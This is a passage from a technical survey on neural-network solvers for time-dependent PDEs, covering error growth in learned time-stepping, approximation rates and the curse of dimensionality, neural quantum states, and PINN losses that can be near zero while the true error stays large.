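The first bracket is the new error, at most $\varepsilon$. The second is the old error after one true step, which is at most $L$ times as large as before. Here the sensitivity $L$ is the largest factor by which $\Phi$ stretches the distance between two states. The error $e_n$ after $n$ steps therefore satisfies $e_{n+1}\le\varepsilon+Le_n$, and starting from $e_0=0$ we get

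$$e_n\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1},$$

or $n\varepsilon$ if $L=1$. This is the discrete version of the Grönwall bound in the previous section. Qin and colleagues prove it for their networks, and *IADR* (2026), a neural operator for moving interfaces, comes with a bound of the same form.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $n=100$, the bound is about 2.6 for $L=1.05$, 0.1 for $L=1$, and just below 0.02 for $L=0.95$. The first is useless for a solution of size 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require $\varepsilon\approx0.00004$ for 100 steps and $\varepsilon\approx0.0000003$ for 200. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) notes that $L$ is a property of the true dynamics, so better training cannot change it.

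The convection equation has $L=1$, since shifting two profiles does not change the distance between them, and the error can reach the bound. If the network shifts $\sin x$ too far by 0.001 at each step, the error is 0.001 after one step and 0.1 after 100. After about 3,142 steps, the predicted crest is at the true trough.

Shorter steps do not help by themselves. If differences grow at rate $C$, then $L=e^{Ch}$, and over a total time $T=nh$ the bound is roughly

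$$\frac{\varepsilon}{h}\cdot\frac{e^{CT}-1}{C}.$$

Halving $h$ doubles this bound if $\varepsilon$ stays the same, and leaves it unchanged only if $\varepsilon$ halves too. Li and colleagues found that for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, very short steps were hard to learn because the input and output are nearly equal and the network tends to copy its input, while very long steps were hard because the system is chaotic. Training the network to predict only the change over each step helped when the steps were short.

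*Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) splits the error differently, adding and subtracting $N(u_n)$ instead of $\Phi(v_n)$. This gives the same formula with the network's sensitivity in place of the true map's. The one-step error then matters only at true states, which is where the training data are. But we now need to know how sensitive the network is, and we can't infer that from how close its values are to the true ones. For example, the map $0.95u+0.001\sin(1000u)$ is always within 0.001 of $0.95u$, but its slope reaches 1.95.

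### Leaving the set

The bound with the true $L$ uses the one-step error at the *predicted* states. The approximation theorem bounds that error only on the compact set we chose, and the predicted states can leave that set.

The convection step leaves the height $a$ of a wave $a\sin x$ unchanged. Suppose that a network acts on the height as

$$N(a)=a+0.001+\max(0,\,a-1).$$

The network's error in one step is exactly 0.001 for heights up to 1. A wave that starts at height 0.95 passes 1 at step 51, and from then on its excess over 1 roughly doubles at every step. At step 100 the predicted height is above $10^{12}$, whereas the bound $n\varepsilon$ would limit the error to 0.1.

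Qin and colleagues leave the same gap. They assume the network is accurate on the convex hull of the training data, then rely on that accuracy at predicted states, which may lie outside the hull. They avoid the problem in their experiments by sampling widely. In one test, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 80 tanh neurons on a predator–prey model with a varying external input. The training data were 20,000 pairs of states, with starting states spread uniformly over the square $[0,5]^2$. Over 1,000 time steps of 0.1, the network's error fluctuated around 0.001.

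*Generalization Error Bounds for Picard-Type Operator Learning in Nonlinear Parabolic PDEs* (2026) gives a long-run bound that contains the largest error over all states the run visits, including predicted ones. Controlling that error is "an additional requirement" that the training guarantee does not supply. The method also clips each predicted state to an allowed range of values. This prevents a blow-up, but a clipped profile can still be unlike anything in the training data.

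If we fix the number of steps beforehand, we can add a margin to the set on which the network is accurate, so that its predictions stay inside. In the example, we can ask for an accuracy of 0.001 on heights up to 1.1 instead of 1. A wave that starts at or below 1 then cannot leave the set within 100 steps. In general, we take all states that the true system reaches in $n$ steps, add a margin, and choose $\varepsilon$ so small that the accumulated error stays within the margin.

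This needs more care for partial differential equations, because the set of all profiles within a margin is not compact. Li and colleagues use a neural operator whose outputs all lie in one finite-dimensional space, where closed and bounded sets are compact. Their theorem covers any step map that is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its sensitivity is finite near each state. For every compact set of starting profiles, every $n$ and every tolerance, some neural operator stays within the tolerance of the true solution for the first $n$ steps. The operator may depend on $n$, and Li and colleagues state that the theorem does not extend to an infinite horizon.

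A similar theorem holds when the network learns the velocity instead of the step. In a neural ordinary differential equation, a network $\hat f$ is the right-hand side and a standard solver moves the state forward. Theorem 3.8 of *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) states that for every tolerance there is a deep network $\hat f$ whose solutions, from every admissible starting state, exist up to time $T$, remain in the compact set, and stay within that tolerance of the true solutions throughout. The network has to match the slopes of the true velocity as well as its values, because the error bound depends on the sensitivity of $\hat f$.

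In *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders*, Ballini, Gambarini and colleagues (2026) learn such an equation for a compressed state made up of far fewer numbers. Their bound assumes enough data and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. Even then, the bound contains the factor $e^{LT}$, where $L$ is now the sensitivity of the velocity. This factor is about 22,000 for $LT=10$.

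### Systems that forget errors

A guarantee for all time needs an assumption about the system, the simplest being $L<1$. The heat equation on $[0,\pi]$ with both ends held at 0 satisfies it. Over a time step $h$, the root-mean-square difference between any two solutions shrinks to at most $e^{-h}$ times its size, so $L=0.95$ for $h\approx0.051$. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon=0.001$, the accumulated error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)=0.02$. The network needs this one-step accuracy only at states within 0.02 of those the true system visits, because its predictions cannot leave that region.

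*Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bishop, 2022) proves a result of this kind for systems with random inputs and unbounded states. The result does not require every step to bring states closer together. In one of the paper's examples, each step picks at random between two maps. Each map stretches one direction by a factor of 10/9 and halves the other, and the stretched direction differs between the two maps. A single step can increase the average distance between two states, but two steps together reduce it by at least a tenth.

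A weaker assumption is that the system is dissipative, meaning that every trajectory eventually enters some bounded set and stays there. Li and colleagues use the condition

$$\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2\le\alpha-\beta\|u\|^2,$$

which forces the state to shrink whenever $\|u\|^2>\alpha/\beta$. Take $\alpha=\beta=1$ and a state of size at most $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. Integrating the inequality shows that after a time of 0.1 its size is at most $\sqrt{1+e^{-0.2}}\approx1.349$. A network within 0.06 of the true step on this ball therefore maps the ball into itself, and its predictions stay there for ever. For an ordinary differential equation the ball is compact, so the classical theorem provides such a network.

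This closes the second gap but not the first. The one-step error stays below 0.06 at every step, but if $L>1$ the accumulated error can still grow as large as the ball.

### Chaotic systems

As with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation in the previous section, no approximate method can follow one chaotic trajectory for long, so researchers aim for accurate long-run statistics instead, such as the average kinetic energy of a turbulent flow. In an ergodic system, the averages over one long run are the same for almost every starting state. Mathematicians have proved that the Lorenz equations, a model with three variables, are ergodic. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and Navier–Stokes equations, Li and colleagues rely on numerical evidence.

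Some methods build boundedness into the network. Li and colleagues switch to the map $u\mapsto\lambda u$, with $\lambda<1$, whenever the state gets too large. *ECO* (2025) instead learns an energy-like function and constrains the network so that states return to a region where this function is small. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024) tests the same idea on two chaotic systems. Without the constraint, the model blew up in finite time. With it, the long-run statistics matched those of the true system.

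Bounded predictions can still have the wrong statistics. A network that multiplies the height of a convection wave by 0.999 at each step has a one-step error of at most 0.001 for heights up to 1, but after 5,000 steps less than 1% of its height remains. Errors in conserved quantities also accumulate. If each step adds 0.01% to the total charge, 1,000 steps add about 10%. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts in a 1D Drift Diffusion Poisson* (2026) studies this for charges that drift and diffuse in their own electric field. It measures charge and lowest density separately from the one-step error, since a prediction with a small average error can contain negative densities that spoil later steps. Building conservation into the step made long runs more stable.

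For conventional solvers of ordinary differential equations, theorems guarantee that the set of long-run states approaches the true one as the time step shrinks. Li and colleagues say that nobody had extended these theorems to their networks, so the evidence that a learned step reproduces the long-run statistics comes from experiments.

Their most telling experiment used a two-dimensional turbulent flow at a Reynolds number of 5,000 (higher values mean stronger turbulence). They trained two networks on time steps of 0.1, and also trained one of them to halve random states far from those the flow visits. The relative one-step errors on test data were nearly the same, 0.1543 with the extra training and 0.1545 without. But after a disturbance of size around 10, the network without the extra training never recovered, while the other recovered quickly even from a disturbance of size around 10,000.

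In a milder flow, at a Reynolds number of 40, they trained on 72,000 snapshots and ran the network for 10,000 steps. It reproduced the distributions of energy and dissipation better than two other architectures. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with time steps of 1, the network followed the true trajectory until about $t=50$, compared with about $t=20$ for two recurrent networks. Over 1,000 steps it matched most statistics well, but all three networks missed the correlation between distant points.

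## How large must the network be?

The universal approximation theorems guarantee that the lowest attainable error falls to 0 as the network grows, but not how fast. A rate of approximation bounds the error by something like $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ measures the size of the network. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) describes the search for such rates as a search for properties of a function that make the error fall at a given speed. Continuity alone does not guarantee a rate, because the error can fall arbitrarily slowly for some continuous functions. Most theorems therefore assume that the function has a certain number of bounded derivatives. Depending on the assumption, approximating a solution with ten inputs can take billions of weights or a few thousand.

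### The cost of each extra input

Take functions on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions whose derivatives up to order $s$ are at most 1. The tanh networks of the second section replace such a function by polynomials on $N^d$ small cubes, with an error of order $N^{-s}$. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $N\approx\varepsilon^{-1/s}$, and each small cube needs a few numbers of its own, which gives

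$$W\approx\varepsilon^{-d/s}$$

weights, ignoring constants. With $s=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 10 for $d=1$, 1,000 for $d=3$ and 10 billion for $d=10$. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

A space-time network takes time as an extra input, so $d=4$ for the heat equation in three space dimensions. If the residual must be small too, each order of differentiation in the equation reduces the smoothness in the rate by one. For a solution with four bounded derivatives and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the rate gives a network size of about 100 for approximating the solution's values but $\varepsilon^{-4/2}=10{,}000$ for its second derivatives.

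Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved that ReLU networks nearly reach this rate, with $\varepsilon^{-d/s}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ weights and a depth of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The difficulty is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear while the local polynomials contain products. The solution is to square numbers with a zigzag. Let $g(x)$ rise from 0 to 1 on the first half of $[0,1]$ and fall back to 0 on the second half, which takes three ReLU neurons. Applying $g$ repeatedly, $j$ times in all, gives a sawtooth $g_j$ with $2^{j-1}$ teeth, and

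$$x-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_j(x)}{4^j}$$

differs from $x^2$ by at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. Nine rounds, with about four neurons each, bring the error below one in a million. A network with one hidden layer would need about 350 neurons for this, because each neuron adds only one kink. Products then follow from $xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$.

### A lower bound when the weights vary continuously

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method can beat this rate if its weights depend continuously on the function being approximated. If $W$ weights chosen this way are enough to approximate every function in the class within $\varepsilon$, then $W\ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ for some constant $c>0$. As Yarotsky restates the theorem, it assumes nothing about how the weights determine the approximation, so it covers every architecture and activation function.

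We can see why by placing $n$ separate bumps side by side in the cube and multiplying the $i$-th bump by a number $y_i$ between $-1$ and $1$. If the bumps are no higher than about $n^{-s/d}$, their sum stays in the class for every choice of the $y_i$. With two bumps, the possible values of $y=(y_1,y_2)$ form a square. A single weight $w(y)$ that depends continuously on $y$ must take the same value at some pair of opposite points $y$ and $-y$ on the square's boundary, because $w(y)-w(-y)$ changes sign as $y$ moves along the boundary from any point to its opposite. The function given by that $y$ and its negative therefore receive the same approximation. At least one bump has full height there, so the two functions differ by twice the bump height, and the approximation misses one of them by at least the bump height. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem gives the same conclusion for $n$ bumps and fewer than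 $n$ weights. Taking $n=W+1$ shows that the error with $W$ weights is at least of order $W^{-s/d}$.

This matters for time-stepped networks because their weights solve an ordinary differential equation and cannot jump. If we fit the initial weights by a continuous rule and evolve them by a well-behaved equation, the weights at time $t$ depend continuously on the starting profile. For the convection equation, each profile at time $t$ comes from exactly one starting profile, so the weights also depend continuously on the current profile, and the lower bound holds at every time. Such a method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights if it must handle every smooth profile. The bound does not apply to a single solution, whose profiles form only a curve.

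*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes that networks do no better than wavelets or adaptive finite elements on the classical smoothness classes if their weights must depend continuously on the function being approximated, but it warns against concluding that networks offer nothing new. Continuity is also a weak requirement, since a continuous rule for choosing the weights may still be impossible to carry out numerically. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) describes a stricter requirement that small changes in the function cause only proportionally small changes in the weights, and vice versa. Even then, finding the best weights can be NP-hard, and no fast general algorithm is known for such problems.

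### Storing details in the digits of a weight

Without the continuity condition, the number of weights needed for functions with bounded slope ($s=1$) can drop from about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ to about $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, as Yarotsky (2018) proved in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*. For $d=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 100 weights instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants.

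The construction starts with a piecewise linear approximation on a coarse grid, which leaves a small correction to make on each patch of the grid. It rounds this correction on a much finer grid, in steps chosen so that neighbouring rounded values differ by $-1$, 0 or 1. It stores these differences as the digits 0, 1 and 2 of a single number in base 3. For example, the differences $1,0,-1$ become $0.210$ in base 3, which is $7/9$. To read them back, the network multiplies by 3 to get $2\tfrac13$, subtracts the whole part 2, multiplies the remaining $\tfrac13$ by 3 to get 1, and so on. Each digit takes a few more layers.

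To reach $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, the depth and the number of digits in a single weight must both grow almost in proportion to the number of weights. An ordinary double-precision number holds about 33 digits in base 3. Some neurons must also be extremely steep, with slopes above 3 raised to the number of digits. The weights also depend discontinuously on the profile. If a small change in the profile moves one rounded value to the next step, a digit changes, and a change in the first digit shifts the weight by at least $\tfrac13$. A time-stepped network that follows a smooth path of weights therefore cannot use this encoding.

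Extreme depth weakens the curse of dimensionality but does not remove it. Suppose the cube contains $n$ bumps, each of which can be switched on or off. A network that can approximate every function in the class must be able to reproduce all $2^n$ patterns, but a ReLU network with $W$ weights can produce every pattern on at most about $W^2$ points. Hence $W$ must be at least of order $\sqrt n$, which leads to $W\ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$. For $s=2$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$ is 100,000, compared with 10 billion for $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$.

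### Functions that are averages

To escape the curse we need a property other than smoothness. Barron found one in 1993. Suppose that a function is a sum of waves,

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\cos(\omega_k\cdot x+\varphi_k),\qquad a_k>0,$$

possibly with infinitely many terms, and let $A$ be the sum of the $a_k$. If we pick wave $k$ with probability $a_k/A$, then $f(x)$ is the expected value of $A\cos(\omega_k\cdot x+\varphi_k)$. Drawing $n$ waves at random and averaging them gives a network of $n$ cosine neurons whose mean squared error is at most $A^2/n$ on average over the draws. At least one draw is as good as the average, so there is a network with a root mean square error of at most $A/\sqrt n$, in any dimension.

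For $A=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this takes 10,000 neurons. In ten dimensions each neuron has 12 weights, so the network has 120,000 weights, compared with 10 billion at the general rate for $s=2$. In one dimension it has 30,000 weights, compared with about 10 at the general rate. Barron's theorem is for S-shaped neurons, which approximate each wave with a sum of steps. Faster waves need more steps, so its bound contains the sum of $a_k|\omega_k|$ instead of $A$.

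These sums can grow exponentially with $d$. The product of $\left(\sin x_j+\tfrac13\sin3x_j\right)$ over all $d$ inputs never exceeds 1 in absolute value, but it has $A=(4/3)^d$. Reaching an error of 0.01 then takes up to about 3 million neurons for $d=10$ and $3\times10^{16}$ for $d=50$.

### Solutions that are averages over random paths

Some differential equations have solutions that are averages by nature. For the heat equation $\partial u/\partial t=\Delta u$ on the whole space, the Feynman–Kac formula states that

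$$u(x,t)=\mathbb E\big[u_0(x+\sqrt{2t}\,Z)\big],$$

where $u_0$ is the starting temperature, $Z$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal random numbers and $\mathbb E$ denotes the average over them. In other words, let a particle wander at random from $x$ for a time $t$. The temperature at $x$ is the average starting temperature at the places where the particle can end up.

The Monte Carlo method estimates such an average from $n$ random samples $z_1,\dots,z_n$. A network can imitate it. Let $\phi$ be a network that approximates $u_0$. Then

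$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x+\sqrt{2t}\,z_i)$$

is a network too, made of $n$ copies of $\phi$ side by side, because a shift of the input only changes the biases in the first layer. If $|u_0|\le1$, the root mean square sampling error is at most $1/\sqrt n$, so 10,000 copies give 0.01 whatever the dimension. As with Barron's waves, some set of samples is at least as good as the average one, and the proof does not need to find it. The size of the whole network grows only polynomially with $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, provided that the size of $\phi$ does.

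The same argument works for the Kolmogorov equations

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\mu(x)\cdot\nabla u+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma(x)\sigma(x)^{\top}\nabla^2u\big),$$

in which the drift $\mu$ and the noise strength $\sigma$ are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. For a fixed sequence of random kicks, the end of the path is then an affine function of its start, so each copy remains an ordinary network. In the Black–Scholes equation, which prices financial options, each random path multiplies every share price by some factor. The convection equation is the case without noise, $\sigma=0$ and $\mu=-\beta$. All paths from $x$ end at $x-\beta t$, so one copy is enough.

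Grohs, Jentzen and colleagues used this idea to bound the size of networks that approximate the solution at one fixed time. A PINN's network must also cover all times and have accurate derivatives. De Ryck and Mishra, in *Generic bounds on the approximation error for physics-informed (and) operator learning* (2022), showed how to build such a network from the fixed-time ones. They cut $[0,T]$ into $M$ pieces and build a Taylor polynomial in time on each, estimating the derivatives from networks for nearby times. If the solution has $q$ bounded time derivatives and each fixed-time network has error $\varepsilon$, the error in value is at most a constant times $M^{-q}+\varepsilon$, and the network is about $M$ times as wide as a fixed-time one.

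The bound for the residual requires a larger network. For the heat equation, it multiplies the fixed-time errors by about $M^2/h^2$, where $h$ is the spacing of the finite differences used in the proof to control the space derivatives. With $M=100$ and $h=0.01$, the factor is $10^8$. The required size still grows only like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that does not depend on $d$. For very smooth solutions the exponent approaches $2+\beta_0$, where the 2 comes from the sampling and $\beta_0$ from approximating the initial condition. The size also depends on another quantity, and polynomial growth of that quantity in $d$ has been proved only for some Kolmogorov equations.

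Networks can be enormous even when their size grows polynomially. With four bounded derivatives in time and in space, and $\beta_0$ close to 0, the exponent is about 7, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives a width of order $10^{14}$. The general rate for second derivatives, $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, is smaller when there are fewer than 14 inputs. De Ryck and Mishra do not aim for the best exponents, and they recommend the standard results in low dimensions.

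They prove a similar result for nonlinear equations of the form $\partial u/\partial t=\Delta u+F(u)$ with a polynomial $F$, such as the Allen–Cahn equation, provided that the solution's derivatives grow at most polynomially with $d$. For operator learning, where the network must handle many starting profiles, their bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality only if the profiles get smoother as the dimension rises. If the profiles have $r$ bounded derivatives, a DeepONet needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ sensors. In ten dimensions with $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 100 sensors for $r=10$ but 10 billion for $r=2$. These results cover the number of weights and sensors, but not the number of training samples.

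### Fixed functions against adjustable neurons

One classical method represents a solution as a combination of $n$ fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. A neural network also adjusts the functions (its neurons), because its inner weights move and reshape them. Barron proved that for his class of functions, no fixed set of $n$ functions can guarantee an error below order $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many functions, while halving the error bound in his theorem for networks takes four times as many neurons.

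For transport problems the gap appears even in one dimension. Suppose a step travels from left to right across $[0,1]$, so that the solution at time $t$ is 1 to the left of $t$ and 0 to the right. As the fourth section noted, the error with $n$ fixed functions then falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. To see why, suppose the interval is divided into $2n$ equal blocks. The functions that are 1 on one block and 0 elsewhere are orthogonal to each other, and $n$ fixed functions can capture at most half of their total squared size. At least one block therefore has an error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$ or more. Each block is the difference between two positions of the step, so the error at one of these positions is at least $1/(4\sqrt n)$. An error of 0.01 at every $t$ thus requires at least 625 fixed functions, while a single steep tanh neuron plus a constant can achieve it by changing only one bias.

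Smoother profiles need fewer fixed functions, but still many. Hesthaven and colleagues move a narrow Gaussian pulse, with a standard deviation of 0.015, across the same interval at speed 0.8. Reproducing 401 snapshots of it to double precision takes at least 150 fixed functions, although the snapshots differ only in the position of the pulse. But for some diffusion problems, the error with fixed functions falls exponentially with $n$, so adjustable neurons offer less of an advantage.

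### Growth with the length of time

The network size needed may also depend on how long the solution runs. For the convection equation with $\beta=50$ up to $t=1$, the phase $x-\beta t$ ranges from $2\pi$ down to $-50$, about nine periods. The staircase from the first section uses 629 steps per period for an error of 0.01, so covering this range takes about 5,600 tanh neurons. This number grows in proportion to $\beta$ and to the final time once these are large. A general-purpose grid in $x$ and $t$ would need more neurons, because it does not use the fact that the solution depends only on $x-\beta t$.

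With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, this growth is unavoidable. At a suitable fixed position, the wave has 16 crests and troughs between $t=0$ and $t=1$. If the network's largest error is below 1, its output must be positive at every crest and negative at every trough, which takes at least 14 kinks in time and so at least 14 neurons. Each further unit of time requires about 16 more neurons. In a deeper network, the number of neurons need only grow logarithmically with the length of time. Five rounds of the zigzag $g$ give 16 teeth, enough for the nine periods, and a small network that computes $\cos(\pi z)$ from the height $z$ of the zigzag turns each tooth into a wave. Doubling the length of time then takes only one more round.

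A single sine neuron avoids the growth altogether, and so does a time-stepped tanh network, as the third section showed. The growth therefore depends on the choice of network as well as on the solution. (How width affects training in practice comes later.)

### Quantum systems after a sudden change

For the convection equation, we know the solution and can choose the network to suit it. Quantum many-body dynamics is a harder test. A chain of 20 spins, each up or down, has $2^{20}$ (about a million) configurations, and its quantum state assigns a complex number to each. A neural quantum state is a network that takes a configuration and returns its number. Universality is easy to prove here because there are finitely many configurations, and a network with one ReLU neuron for each can represent any state exactly. The question is whether far fewer weights are enough.

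Lin and Pollmann (2021), in *Scaling of neural-network quantum states for time evolution*, started such a chain in a simple state and let it evolve after a quench, a sudden change in the forces acting on the spins. They computed the exact state at a series of times and trained networks to reproduce it. They measured the error by the infidelity, which is 0 for identical states and 1 for states with no overlap. For each network, they recorded how long the infidelity stayed below 0.001.

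The number of weights needed grew exponentially with that time. Changing the network's width, depth, filter size or shortcut connections barely altered the growth rate. Convolutional networks, which share weights between positions, needed about a tenth as many weights as fully connected ones, but the number grew in much the same way. Matrix-product states, an established compressed format for chains, also grew exponentially in size, but more slowly than the networks.

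An experiment of this kind gives only an upper bound on the network size needed, since better training might find a smaller network that works. Krinitsin, Rigo and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric inflation of deviations challenges neural quantum states*, repeated the near-critical quench with an improved optimizer, starting each fit from the weights found for the previous time, and needed far fewer weights. Two of their architectures stayed in the same range as matrix-product states. The number of weights still grew exponentially with time, but much more slowly, and they attribute most of the earlier steepness to optimization. In a second quench, to the critical point of a simpler model, networks with between $10^4$ and $10^5$ weights reproduced the state up to time 2.25, in units set by the coupling between neighbouring spins. At time 1, the infidelity fell roughly as the inverse square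 of the number of weights.

The fitted weights also appeared to follow a continuous path, since their speed stayed finite when Krinitsin and colleagues shortened the interval between fits. But the time-stepping method of the fourth section did not stay on that path. Starting from time 0, it reached an infidelity of about 0.01 at time 1, while a direct fit with the same kind of network reached 0.00002. They attribute this to weight changes that barely affect the state at one time but can greatly affect it later. Small numerical errors of this kind are harmless until about time 0.5 and then spoil the state. Matrix-product states evolved by the same rule did not have this problem. Larger networks did not fix the time-stepped runs, so a failed run is poor evidence that the network was too small.

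Results are more favourable in two dimensions. According to *Simulating dynamics of correlated matter with neural quantum states* (2025), a review, most results in one set of benchmarks converged quickly as the networks grew, so network size was not the main limit over the times reached. Lin and Pollmann point out that this earlier work used polynomial activation functions, which lack the universal approximation property. *Paths towards time evolution with larger neural-network quantum states* (2024) reports that more weights gave more accurate evolution for a chain of 14 spins. Lin and Pollmann also suggest enlarging the network as time passes, so that the simple early states do not require as much computation as the later ones.

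*Real-time Dynamics in 3D for up to 1000 Qubits* (2026) cites the universal approximation theorem to explain why larger networks can systematically improve accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a good network exists for each state, but the obvious construction, with one neuron per configuration, would need $2^{1000}$ neurons, or about $10^{301}$. The practical case for these simulations therefore depends on how quickly the results converge as the network grows.

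## Does a small training loss mean a small error?

A small training loss does not by itself mean a small error. For the convection equation, a residual that is small everywhere guarantees a small error. But the training loss measures the residual only at the collocation points, and a network can satisfy the equation at all of them and still be wrong almost everywhere. For some other equations, the error can be large even when the mean squared residual over the whole region is tiny.

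### From the residual to the error

A stability estimate bounds the error of a candidate solution by the size of its residual and of its initial and boundary errors. Let $u$ be the true solution of the convection equation, $v$ a candidate with residual $r$, and $w=v-u$ the error. Since $u$ has zero residual,

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}=r.$$

Now follow a point that moves with the wave, $x=x_0+\beta t$. By the chain rule, the left side is the rate at which $w$ changes along this path, so

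$$w(x_0+\beta t,\,t)=w(x_0,0)+\int_0^t r(x_0+\beta s,\,s)\,ds.$$

The error at time $t$ is therefore at most the largest initial error plus $t$ times the largest residual. If both are at most 0.001, the error at $t=1$ is at most 0.002 for any speed $\beta$.

A path that leaves the interval at the right end re-enters at the left. If the candidate is not exactly periodic, the error along the path jumps there by the mismatch between the two ends. At $\beta=50$ a path crosses at most eight times by $t=1$, so the error can include up to eight of these jumps. Networks that take $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs have no mismatch.

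Training minimizes mean squares instead of maxima, but these also bound the error here. The argument of the fourth section, with a growth constant of 0, shows that the root mean square error at any time up to $T$ is at most its initial value plus $T$ times the root mean square residual over the whole region. For $T=1$ and an exactly periodic candidate, if the exact loss (with integrals in place of sums) is $J$, this error is at most $\sqrt{2J}$. A loss of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an error of at most about 0.014, and halving this bound requires dividing the loss by four.

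### Zero loss at the points

Suppose that the collocation points lie in rows at fixed times, and consider

$$v(x,t)=s(t)\,\sin(x-\beta t),$$

where $s$ stays at 1 up to some row, falls to 0 before the next row and remains 0. The residual is $s'(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$, which is 0 wherever $s$ is constant, and so at every collocation point. The initial and boundary errors are 0 too. The training loss is exactly zero, yet after the fall $v$ is 0 everywhere while the true wave continues at full height.

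The exact loss is far from zero. If $s$ falls linearly over a duration $\tau$, then $s'=-1/\tau$ during the fall. The average of $\sin^2$ over a period is $\tfrac12$, so for $T=1$ the mean squared residual is

$$\int_{\text{fall}}\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,dt=\frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other shape of fall of the same duration has a smaller mean square. So with 20 rows, 1/19 apart, the exact loss is at least 9.5, whereas the constant function 0 has a loss of 0.5. With 101 rows, the exact loss is at least 50, but the training loss is still zero.

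Random points ruled out the example in the first section, but they do not rule out this one, because any finite set of points leaves gaps in time. With 10,000 random points on the unit interval, the longest gap is typically about 0.001, and a fall inside it has a mean squared residual of at least 500. The network must then be very steep, so training is less likely to produce it. Redrawing the points during training is a stronger remedy and a common practice. *Physics-informed neural networks for form-finding of unilateral membrane structures* (2026) uses it. If the fall lasts 0.01, a fresh set of 400 random points has about a 2% chance of missing it, and several sets in a row almost never all miss it.

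Doumèche and colleagues prove that small networks are enough for this kind of failure. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns a wire from $-1$ to $1$ that starts with a bell-shaped temperature, with both ends held at 0. Four neurons per layer suffice: for any collocation, initial and boundary points, however many, some sequence of tanh networks has a training loss that tends to 0 and an exact loss that tends to infinity. With one hidden layer, we can write such a sequence down:

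$$\tanh(x+\tfrac12+pt)-\tanh(x-\tfrac12+pt)+\tanh(\tfrac12+pt)-\tanh(\tfrac32+pt),\qquad p\to\infty.$$

At $t=0$ this is the starting profile. Once $pt$ is large, all four neurons output almost 1 and cancel, so the wire cools almost instantly. With $p=1000$, the residual is below 0.0002 in size wherever $t\ge0.01$, but about 600 at $x=0$ and $t=0$. The proof extends to any equation that a locally constant function satisfies, including the convection, wave, Maxwell and Navier–Stokes equations.

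Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, reaches the more general conclusion that, for sufficiently wide networks and any finite set of points, if the loss has a minimizer, it has infinitely many, some of them arbitrarily far from the true solution. Langer also studies a variant that replaces the derivatives in the residual with differences between neighbouring grid values. In the example above, with 20 rows, the difference quotient across the fall has an amplitude of 19, so the loss is no longer zero. If the grid equations have a unique solution, every network with zero loss agrees with it at the grid points. The network then has the same error as the grid method at those points, and the loss does not constrain its values between them.

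### Penalties on steep networks

All the bad networks above require large weights, so Doumèche and colleagues first add a ridge penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. For a given architecture, a bound on the weights also bounds every derivative of the network, so the residual cannot change much between closely spaced points. Their Theorem 4.6 covers tanh networks with at least two hidden layers and equations that are polynomial in the solution and its derivatives. Let $n$ be the number of collocation points or the number of initial and boundary points, whichever is smaller, and set $\lambda=n^{-\kappa}$. As $n$ grows, the exact loss of the network that minimizes the penalized training loss tends to the lowest exact loss the architecture can reach.

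The prescribed $\lambda$ falls extremely slowly as the number of points grows. For two hidden layers and a first-order linear equation such as convection, $\kappa=1/84$, so $\lambda$ is still about 0.85 with a million points and reaches 0.01 only with $10^{168}$. In the convection example, setting every weight to 0 gives a total loss of 0.5, so with $\lambda\approx0.85$ the squared weights of the best network sum to at most 0.59. A network with two hidden layers and such small weights has a slope of at most 0.09, so it is almost flat. Doumèche and colleagues say that a smaller $\lambda$ should be enough for any particular equation. In practice, they suggest using fresh points to estimate the gap between the training loss and the exact loss, and choosing the smallest $\lambda$ that prevents overfitting.

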